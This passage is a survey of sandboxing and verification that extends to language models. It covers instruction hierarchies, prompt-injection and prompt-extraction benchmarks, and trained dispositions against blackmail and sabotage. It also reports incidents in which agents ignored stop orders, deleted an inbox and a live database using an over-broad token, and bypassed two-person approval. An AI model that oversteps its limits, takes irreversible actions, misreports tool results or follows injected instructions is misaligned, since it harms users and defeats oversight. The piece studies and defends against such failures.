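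A more recent system, Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), slows ARM programs by about 7%, according to Yedidia (2024) in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*. Its verifier is just a list of permitted instructions, which a program may use in any order. This let Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) examine each instruction separately in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*. They set conditions on the registers, such as that one register always holds the start of the program's memory area. Then they checked that if the conditions hold before an instruction, it touches nothing outside the area, and either the conditions still hold afterwards or the program stops. If every instruction passes, any program made from them also stays within its memory area.

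ARM instructions are 32 bits long, so about 4.3 billion are possible. Checking every instruction that LFI permits took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of two versions, and found no errors in the verifier. Earlier versions had errors because a few permitted instructions changed registers in ways the designers hadn't noticed. The proof doesn't cover LFI's runtime, the trusted code that handles a program's requests for files or network access.

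### WebAssembly and its compilers

Google announced in 2017 that it would phase out Native Client in most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly, a portable program format that the browser compiles into machine code. WebAssembly is now one of the most widely used forms of software fault isolation, according to *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025). The network companies Fastly and Cloudflare use WebAssembly to run many customers' code inside a single process.

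In this design the compiler inserts the safety checks and then optimises the program. Optimisation can move a check or delete one that looks redundant, and a mistake there can break the isolation. Johnson, Thien and colleagues, in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"), returned to the older approach and wrote a verifier for the finished machine code. They proved its method sound and tested the verifier on programs including 103 from Fastly's customers. Such a verifier is much simpler than an optimising compiler, which leaves less room for mistakes.

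In April 2026 the developers of Wasmtime, a leading program for running WebAssembly outside browsers, published 12 security advisories at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. They had found 11 of the faults in three weeks with tools based on language models. Two were critical and could let code escape its sandbox, although neither affected the configuration most common in production. One of the critical faults was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) explains that the code had changed since then and nobody had updated the formal model, so the proof held only for an older version. When the developers updated the model, the verification revealed the same fault.

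Some attacks can succeed without the untrusted code breaking any rule about memory. Modern processors guess which instructions come next, run them early, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces, which Spectre attacks use to recover secrets. Taram, Rudek and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of software fault isolation and propose a small addition to processors to deal with it.

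### Untrusted programs inside the Linux kernel

Linux applies the same idea in kernel mode, where it runs small programs in a format called eBPF that filter network traffic or record system activity. The hardware doesn't confine code inside the kernel, so Linux relies on a verifier that checks each program when it loads and admits it only if it can prove that every path through the program stays within permitted memory and ends.

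The verifier rejects programs it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte space. The first record takes up *n* bytes, where *n* is at most 800, and the second may use the remaining 800 − *n*, so the total never exceeds 800. But the verifier tracks the range of each quantity separately. It calculates that the second record could start as late as byte 800 and be as long as 800 bytes. It therefore rejects the program because the record could reach byte 1,600.

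In such cases, two research projects let developers supply a mathematical proof, which a small checker in the kernel examines. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one of these checkers, which is part of an experimental add-on, not Linux's standard verifier. Some of the bugs would have let unsafe programs into the kernel. The researchers wrote a replacement checker and proved it sound, and it ran 1.3 times as fast.

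The standard verifier has had faults, but *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest share of known eBPF vulnerabilities lay in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions that eBPF programs call while they run. A correct verifier gives little protection if a function it lets programs call is faulty. Programs can also do harm while obeying the memory rules. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine bugs in real eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted, one of which passed about 4 kilobytes of kernel memory to user mode at a time.

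### A kernel within the kernel

The same approach can restrict a kernel's own code. Dautenhahn and colleagues proposed the nested kernel in 2015 and built it into the FreeBSD operating system. According to the Nested Kernel project page, the design puts a small, isolated kernel inside the large one and has it handle every change to the tables that map memory and set memory permissions. Both kernels run in kernel mode.

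The nested kernel marks the tables read-only. On x86 processors, a setting called the write-protect bit controls whether kernel-mode code must obey these markings. To change a table, the outer kernel calls the nested kernel, which checks the request, switches the bit off, makes the change and switches the bit back on.

The outer kernel has enough hardware privilege to switch the bit off, so the designers removed the instructions that do this from its code. The outer kernel can't add them back, because the tables make its code read-only and prevent the processor from executing its data. Native Client used the same technique with segment registers.

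PatchGuard looks for changes after they happen, whereas the nested kernel blocks the write. This makes the nested kernel more like the hypervisor in Microsoft's virtualization-based security, though the hypervisor doesn't need every dangerous instruction to be removed from the code above it.

Separation within one privilege level is especially useful when no higher level is available. *Dorami* (2024) applies it to the most privileged firmware on RISC-V processors. *Asterinas* (2025) describes an experimental kernel that uses the programming language Rust for a similar separation. A small core manages the sensitive resources, and the compiler restricts the rest of the kernel to a safe subset of Rust.

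### Attestation by stopwatch

Software-based attestation is meant to work without privileged hardware or control over what runs. It was designed for cheap devices, such as wireless sensors, that have no security chip to verify their software. A trusted computer sends the device a random number, and the device uses it to calculate a checksum of its entire memory. Malicious software on the device could still give the right answer, but only with extra work to make the altered memory look original. The trusted computer therefore times the reply and rejects a late one. Other schemes fill the device's free memory to leave no room for malicious software.

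Cheating may add very little time. If an uncompromised device takes two seconds to answer and cheating adds 3%, the difference is 60 milliseconds, which is too small to detect reliably over a network whose delays vary by 100 milliseconds. The method also requires knowing exactly what hardware the device has and assuming that no faster machine is helping it. Above all, the designers need to be confident that nobody will find a faster way to calculate the answer, which is hard to prove.

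Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) built attacks on both kinds of scheme and tested them on ordinary commercial sensors. Some of the attacks were general, and others targeted two proposals, SWATT and a family based on a technique called ICE. They argued that the flaws would be difficult to fix. In 2010, Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, who had helped design SWATT, published a rebuttal of some of the paper's claims. Other researchers continued to develop the approach. *Practical analysis framework for software-based attestation scheme* calls it promising but concedes that designing its protocols has been error-prone.

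The doubts about the approach seem justified, whoever was right about particular schemes. The suspect software is already running when the check begins, and it carries out the check itself. The only protection is that cheating takes extra time, measured in milliseconds. Some later designs added a little hardware, such as read-only memory for the checking code and protected storage for a key.

### Why a neural network has no such verifier

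A company that deploys a language model controls when the model runs, so it could check the model first and keep it from altering the check. But nobody has built a verifier that can examine a model and reject it if it would misbehave.

An ordinary verifier could examine the program that runs the model, but this program mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The verifier might prove that the program never writes outside its own memory, but that proof wouldn't cover the text the model produces. A rule about memory is precise because any address is either in the permitted range or not. No one has an equally precise definition of misleading a customer or misusing a password, so a verifier can't prove that a model obeys a rule against either.

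The structure of a network is another obstacle. The proof for LFI works because each instruction has a defined effect and can be judged alone. A single weight can't be judged this way because it contributes a little to a great many outputs, and the weights that help a model write a polite refusal also help it write everything else. Researchers have proved narrow numerical facts about some networks, such as that tiny changes to a particular picture won't change the label a network gives it. These proofs fall far short of showing how a large language model will respond in every conversation it might have.

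Software fault isolation also avoids undecidability by rejecting most programs. This is a minor limitation because a modified compiler can turn ordinary source code into a form that passes. No known method can convert a capable language model into a form that does the same work and is easy to check, so a verifier strict enough to be sound would probably have to reject every useful model.

Developers test models before release, but a test covers only the inputs tried, which was Anderson's objection to testing by attack. Checking what a model produces is more practical. A host can verify a program written by an agent before running it, as it would any other untrusted code. CaMeL, a design for AI agents, uses an interpreter to check each step of a program written by a model.

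## How much authority models give to system prompts

Nobody can verify in advance that a language model will obey a rule, so companies mostly state the rule in the system prompt and train the model to comply. How well this works depends on how much weight the model gives the system prompt when other text in its context window conflicts with it. Researchers have measured this in dozens of models, and the results vary widely.

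### From labels to precedence

The agent harness puts special tokens before each message to mark its role as system, user, tool or model. Another token marks where the message ends. The harness controls these labels. Users can't write system messages, and they can't forge a label if the harness stops typed text from turning into special tokens.

But the label doesn't enforce anything, because a language model has no component that compares the ranks of two instructions. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and also receives the token's position in the sequence, but neither indicates rank. The word "delete" has the same embedding in a developer's rule as in a stranger's email. The model has to infer a sentence's source from the markers, which may be thousands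 of tokens away, and it must have learned in training that one source outranks another.

### Training the hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, and proposed training models to rank their instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and credits them with the first training-based response to the problem.

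A model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be safe from prompt injection but useless. For example, a chatbot that a developer set up to sell cars should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, because the request is compatible with the developer's instructions, but it should refuse an order to sell a car for $1.

Wallace and colleagues generated training examples with compatible instructions and with conflicting ones. For the compatible examples, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For the conflicting examples, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated any instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

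They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a similar model that had not seen them. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without this training, worked much less well. The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as often as before, except in two tests with requests designed to resemble attacks. The researchers expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

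### How often the higher-ranked instruction wins

By 2026, many developers were training their models to follow some version of this hierarchy. McCauley, Kan and Martin, of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested the results in 32 combinations of model and settings (*IH-BENCHMARK*, 2026).

The benchmark contains 2,688 scenarios, of which 2,323 involve a conflict. In 499 of these, the user challenges the system prompt, for example by asking for a word it forbids. In the other 1,824, the user makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of recent emails, and a tool returns text containing a hidden instruction. Some scenarios use simulated agents for coding, retail and health support, which choose their own tools. A model passes if it follows the higher-ranked requirement. Programs graded the responses, with help from another language model where a rule concerned meaning. The researchers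 ran every scenario five times.

Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B-A22B to 97.8% for GPT 5.4 at its medium setting. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time and the user over a tool 69.6% of the time. In the 365 scenarios without a conflict, they succeeded at least 96% of the time on average, so the tasks were not the main difficulty.

Models that did well on one kind of conflict did not always do well on the other. Grok 4.20 followed the system over the user in 92.7% of cases but the user over a tool in only 61.2%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 93.1% and 100.0%. Models rarely resisted a tool's instructions by refusing to do anything. In a sample of 10,000 successful responses to tool conflicts, about 96% also fully or substantially completed the user's task.

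The type of rule mattered too. Models were best at keeping to a permitted topic or attitude, which they did 93.8% of the time when a user pushed against it. They were worst at obeying a ban on all tool calls, at 53.2%. A developer who puts that ban in the prompt is relying on the model for something ordinary software could guarantee, since a harness can decline to carry out the calls.

In tool conflicts, models were better at resisting harmful actions than at resisting changes to what they wrote. They avoided closing other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time but resisted an instruction to misreport a tool's results only 45.4% of the time. Misreporting may be harder to notice because it involves no forbidden action for the harness to detect, only a false summary.

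### What stricter wording achieves

McCauley and colleagues also tested three levels of strictness. For conflicts with the user, the first level only stated the rule, the second added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, and the third also prescribed a refusal. For tool conflicts, the levels were no warning about tool results, a short warning and a detailed one.

| Strictness | System over user | User over tool |
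|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 78.3% | 63.4% |
| Level 2 | 93.2% | 69.3% |
| Level 3 | 85.0% | 76.2% |

The drop in the first column at level 3 comes partly from the scoring. A model had to keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal to pass, so one that declined in its own words failed. The researchers could not tell whether models broke the original rule more often.

Models differed widely on tool conflicts, which the averages don't show. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted the injected instructions about equally, at 31.0% and 31.6%. With the detailed warning, Grok's rate rose to 88.9% and Nova's only to 35.2%. Qwen 3 235B-A22B stayed at about 5%. A developer can't know whether a firmer prompt will help a particular model without testing it.

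Each scenario in the benchmark has only one user message, so the results can't show whether models follow a rule less reliably over a long conversation. Most of the conflicting instructions are harmless, which keeps a model's general refusal to do harm from inflating its score but leaves dangerous requests largely untested. The overall score weights each category of rule equally, regardless of how often such conflicts arise or how much damage they do. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent oversteps when nobody urges it to. Leading developers have since released newer models.

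### Separating authority from position

A model may follow the system prompt because it comes first, rather than because it has higher rank. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with eight open models and 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. In one pair, one instruction asks for JSON, a structured data format, and the other asks for plain prose. In another, one asks for the past tense and the other for the present. A program can check which instruction the model followed.

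The researchers placed the instructions in four arrangements:

- one instruction in the system prompt, with no conflict
- one instruction in the user's message, with no conflict
- one instruction in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message
- both instructions in the user's message, one after the other

The instructions in each pair were also swapped so that an easier instruction would not bias the result. When the instructions did not conflict, every model complied at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user's instruction conflicted, models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of responses, depending on the model.

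The last arrangement, the same-channel control, measures how often the model follows the first of two instructions when both have the same label. The System Authority Delta is the rate at which the model follows the system prompt in a conflict, minus the rate at which it follows the first instruction in the control. Both rates use the plainest wording.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a delta of −0.29, which means that giving an instruction the developer's label made the model less likely to follow it. Suppose the model followed the first of two instructions in 45 of 100 trials when both were in the user's message (an invented figure). If that instruction were moved to the system prompt, the model would follow it in only 16 of 100, since 0.16 − 0.45 = −0.29. The instruction is the same and still comes first, so a model that ignored the label would have a delta of zero.

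This model also produced the lowest figure above, 10%. That figure averages 25 combinations of wording, including emphatic ones, so subtracting the delta from it doesn't give the real control rate.

| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
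| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Only three of the eight models gave the system prompt clearly more authority than its position alone would, and three gave it less. The result for Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the method. That model's message format has no separate system role and places the developer's text in the user's turn, so its delta should be near zero. Among the Gemma 4 models, the delta grew with size. The study doesn't establish why some deltas are negative, but training a model to be helpful in conversation may teach it to favour the user's latest message.

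Stating in the system prompt that it had authority raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, which already favoured the system prompt, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. A similar difference between models may explain why stricter wording helped only some of them in the HiddenLayer tests.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then used Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity just before it replied to predict which instruction it would follow. Their predictions were 97% accurate, compared with 80% when based only on which conflict and wording they had used. When they shifted this activity in the direction associated with following the system prompt, compliance on four of the conflicts rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. This suggests that the model can tell the two instructions apart and that developers could change its tendency to favor the user's.

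All eight models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the conflicts concern format, wording and style in single exchanges. A model that ignores a developer's preference for JSON might still follow a safety rule, or the reverse. The intervention on model internals covers one model and four conflicts.

### Learning the rank or learning the phrase

A model can also pass tests of the hierarchy without having learned it. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that training and testing usually put the attack in the lower-ranked text. A model could therefore do well by recognising suspicious phrases, whoever wrote them.

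To test this, they trained a GPT-3.5 model following Wallace and colleagues. They gave it system prompts with limits, such as a financial assistant that must decline to recommend specific investments, and added a sentence that lifted the limits. When the sentence appeared in the user's message, the model should have refused, and it did so 99.8% of the time. When the sentence appeared in the system prompt, the developer had apparently withdrawn the limit, but the model still refused 99.2% of the time. Before this training, the model refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively, so the training had made it less sensitive to who was giving the instruction.

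The original model responded to the difference in role, but the trained model hardly did. Caution is reasonable because the test had only 50 samples, and a system prompt that sets a limit and then cancels it arguably contradicts itself.

Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B on harmless examples only, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising attacks, but it learned other shortcuts. It associated certain kinds of task with the system role and treated the text nearest the beginning as privileged. When general remarks came before the developer's main instruction, the model's success rate on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. More varied training examples reduced each problem, but the researchers expected new shortcuts to appear. The process they describe, of finding and patching shortcuts, resembles Microsoft's experience with PatchGuard.

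### Putting the role into every token

The shortcuts may arise because the markers are a weak signal. They appear only at the boundaries of a message, and a long document can put thousands of tokens between them. Several researchers have therefore tried to label every token with its role.

Wang and colleagues separated the system and user roles by leaving a gap between their tokens' position numbers. If the last system token is number 8, the first user token might be number 521 instead of 9. In one of their Llama tests, this raised resistance to attempts to extract secrets from 33% to 62%, but in another test, resistance fell from 90% to 85%.

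Instructional segment embedding, the method of Wu and colleagues, trains the model to learn a list of numbers for each role, which is added to the embedding of every token with that role. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but suppose the embedding for "delete" is just (0.2, 0.7), the system role adds (0.1, 0) and the data role adds (0, −0.3). The word becomes (0.3, 0.7) in the system prompt and (0.2, 0.4) in a retrieved document, so later layers can distinguish the two uses without relying on a marker. The method raised average resistance to attack by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another.

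In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) instead rotate pairs of numbers in the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed 90 degrees. A pair that is (0.2, 0.7) when a word appears in an instruction becomes (−0.7, 0.2) when the same word appears in data. They tested this by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. Rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models that had only markers and a written explanation of them. Segment embeddings gave no consistent improvement in the same experiments, which casts some doubt on how far the earlier gains generalize.

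Rotation also reduced the average success rate of injected instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another, without any training on attacks. The models were fairly small, and the method needs software that can identify which text is data. An email program can treat every incoming message as data, but a general chatbot often receives instructions and data mixed in one message.

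These designs make the label much harder to tamper with. Ordinary code outside the model applies the rotation, and nothing in a stranger's email can undo it. The rotation resembles the privileged state bit in a processor in this respect, but a processor blocks privileged operations when the bit is off, while the model has only learned to treat rotated text differently. In the harder benchmark, the model still followed more than a third of the injected instructions.

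### Measured rates and determined opponents

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of agent security, describes how learned defences tend to weaken when testers repeatedly adapt their attacks to them. A compliance rate from a fixed set of scenarios can't measure this weakening.

Even without adapting their approach, users are more likely to get past a rule if they try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may fail consistently on one kind of request and never on another, but being able to retry easily is still a large advantage. Occasional failures may not matter for a rule about tone, but even one may be too many for a rule against sending out customers' records.

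### Why secrecy doesn't protect a system prompt

Many developers tell the model to keep its system prompt confidential. They may want to protect work a competitor could copy, or to hide the rules from people who would look for gaps in them. Wallace and colleagues noted that knowing the prompt can help with other attacks, and that people could easily obtain prompts from models told not to repeat them.

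An instruction to keep the system prompt secret is itself part of the prompt, and the model that reads the prompt also decides whether to reveal it. DVD copy protection had a similar weakness, because each player had to contain a key that its owner was not supposed to see. Training helps here too, since the 63% improvement mentioned above was in resistance to prompt extraction. In the HiddenLayer tests, though, models followed the system prompt's disclosure rules only 82.0% of the time on average when a user challenged them.

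Even a model that never quotes its system prompt would reveal some of it through its behavior. If a chatbot discusses only one company's products and declines to compare them with others, users can fairly easily infer two of its rules. Developers also want it to answer ordinary questions about itself, such as whether it can browse the web, and each truthful answer discloses something. Hiding the prompt completely can require the model to be dishonest. In one of Wallace and colleagues' training examples, a user asks about the first message in the chat, and the model claims that the user's question is the first message.

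Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design therefore applies to prompts. A developer should write a prompt assuming that users will read it, and keep passwords and access keys out of it. The harness can hold a key and use it to contact another service, so the model never needs to see it. Hiding the rest of the prompt may slow an attacker slightly, but its rules have to work even after somebody publishes them.

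### What only an instruction can express

Instructions have these weaknesses, but some rules can't be expressed any other way. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a budgeting chatbot that can record expenses, must be friendly and must never offer professional financial advice. A permission system can control whether the chatbot records an expense, but it can't judge whether a paragraph about pensions amounts to professional advice, because that depends on what the words mean and what the user asked. The model can make that judgment, though imperfectly. The HiddenLayer results are encouraging here, since models did best with rules about topic and attitude, which are among the hardest to turn into permissions.

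Developers also can't foresee every situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, argues that capable models need good judgment for cases that their instructions don't explicitly address. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The new version is organised around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, help people make their own decisions, and show care for those their work affects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also updates the chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the developers' limits.

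A model that relies on judgment has to interpret the rules that constrain it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't yet fully meet the Spec and that it is looking for new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

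### Trained dispositions as a restraint

Training can give a model a lasting tendency to act in some ways and avoid others. Unlike a sentence in the prompt, this tendency is stored in the model's weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users cannot edit them, and the tendency is present in every conversation, even when the developer forgot to state a rule. Users can still write text that leads the model to act against it. Anyone who downloads published weights can also retrain them, and is then in the same position as the owner of a game console or a DVD player.

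In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, studied how far such dispositions carry over to new situations. Earlier tests had placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas, closely matched to the tests, in which an AI behaved properly. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in other, broader audits, so it could make a model look safer than it is.

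Training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice worked better. The training set was 28 times smaller, yet it produced the same improvement on the original tests and better results on a broader audit. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

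Other work at Anthropic suggests why examples of good behaviour may not be enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications, then gave them the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values, because the same examples fit more than one rule and what a model has already learned affects which rule it takes from them. The GPT-3.5 model that refused whoever lifted the limit had a similar problem, because its training examples fitted both the intended rule about rank and a simpler one about suspicious phrases.

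Kutasov and colleagues concluded that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that also teaching the principles behind it appears to work best. The results still depended heavily on the quality of the training data. In the last step of preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

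## Agents that were told what not to do

In HiddenLayer's tests of conflicting instructions, a user or a tool result always contradicted the rule. Agents also break users' rules when nothing contradicts those rules, no attacker interferes, and the agent has no evident aim beyond finishing the job.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent on her Mac mini to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent began deleting mail in bulk.

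Yue was following the agent on her phone. Her screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Windows Central reported that hundreds of emails were lost, whereas Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

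It is unclear why the stop messages failed. The harness may not have passed them to the model in time, or the model may have read them and carried on. Either way, they were more text for the agent to act on, like the original instruction. Ending the processes worked because the operating system has privilege over the agent's software.

### How compaction can drop a rule

Yue blamed compaction. A context window has a fixed size, and a long session can fill it. When it is nearly full, the harness replaces the earlier material with a summary, and the model no longer sees anything the summary left out.

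Suppose a context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 150 (both figures are invented). A test inbox of 100 emails needs 15,000 tokens, so the user's instruction stays in the window word for word. A real inbox of 3,000 emails needs 450,000, so the harness has to condense the session at least twice. A summary might record that the user wants the inbox tidied and that most of the old newsletters can go. That would be accurate, but it omits the instruction to wait for approval, so the next call to the model would list things to delete without saying that the user must approve them first.

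The rule is a few words among hundreds of thousands, and nothing marks it as more important than the newsletters. A harness can keep a user's rules from being lost by copying them into every call, as it usually does with the system prompt.

Yue inferred that compaction had removed her instruction, which fits what she saw, since the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox and failed on a large one. But the published accounts include no record of what the context window held when the deletions began. Yue had beforehand removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's settings files, but she said she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. If she did, the agent may have had two conflicting instructions rather than a missing one.

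The agent admitted breaking Yue's instruction, and the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes it as saying that it remembered the rule. But this doesn't show whether the rule was in its context window when it acted, because Yue's question had just put the rule back there. A model composes such an answer from the text it has at that moment, and it has no separate record of what its context contained an hour earlier. The agent also said it had now saved the rule to memory, which means it had written another sentence for the model to read.

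### PocketOS: the rule and the credential

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, the agent found a credential that didn't match. Crane said the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage area at the company's hosting provider, Railway (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). The volume held the live customer database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the latest backups. Railway kept disaster backups elsewhere, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

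Crane had written project rules for the agent, and Cursor had its own safeguards. He argued that both failed, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, quotes one that forbids destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of source code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover what the agent did, though a sensible employee would have understood its purpose. The agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, although another rule prohibited guessing.

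The agent's power to delete data came from an access token, and none of these sentences gave or removed that power. Abdelwahab describes the incident from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found the token stored on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens that cover a single project or environment, but this one covered everything in the customer's account. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older interface that the agent called carried them out immediately.

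Crane and Railway each stressed the other's share of the blame. Crane wrote that he hadn't given the agent access and that "it found it", while Railway's chief executive called the agent a "rogue customer AI". But they agree on what happened, and by that account the token's permissions mattered more than the wording of the agent's instructions. If the token had covered only staging, Railway would have refused the request, whatever the agent had guessed. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups.

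In July 2025, another coding agent, made by Replit, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for undoing changes, and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 documented incidents involving AI systems with varying autonomy. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the required two-person approval, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The paper concludes that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent was set up, not only on the model. Yue's and Crane's cases support this.

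### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Public incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described a delegation failure, in which the agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted the failures into 23 categories but did not treat the posts as a measure of frequency, because people post about what is unusual or annoying.

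They then showed concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users, who rated as most severe the same failures they considered hardest to notice. Published incidents therefore probably leave out some of the worst cases. A user would easily notice a deleted database but may never find out that an agent opened a private file while producing a correct answer.

### AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a controlled test of whether agents go beyond what their users authorised. The researchers started from 44 real cases of this, taken from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions were unauthorised. In one case, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming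 error and to consult a forum. The agent finds the cause but also posts the user's confidential code on the forum under the user's name.

The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by adding versions with a different setting, different stakes or a different source of pressure. They ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and its verdicts on overstepping matched a human annotator's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

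The sandbox deliberately leaves the forbidden actions possible, so that the test measures the agent's behavior and not the sandbox's restrictions. The agent can always finish the task without taking a forbidden action, and a simulated user answers its questions but never volunteers a warning.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. Rates by configuration ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed its task, and configurations that completed more tasks overstepped neither more nor less than the others.

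More reasoning made no difference overall, though it did for two of the models:

| Model | Overstepping at low effort | Overstepping at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

The changes for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are both statistically significant, but in opposite directions. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice a limit and to find a reason for an exception, and the benchmark can't show which happened.

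Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure. In one version, the agent came across a malicious injection, such as a planted command or a forged approval. In the other, the pressure was ordinary: a vague request, an outdated instruction that still seemed to apply, or a permitted route with more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. This may be partly because developers train models to resist injections. The injections were fixed, whereas real attackers adapt, so the result doesn't show that attackers are the smaller danger.

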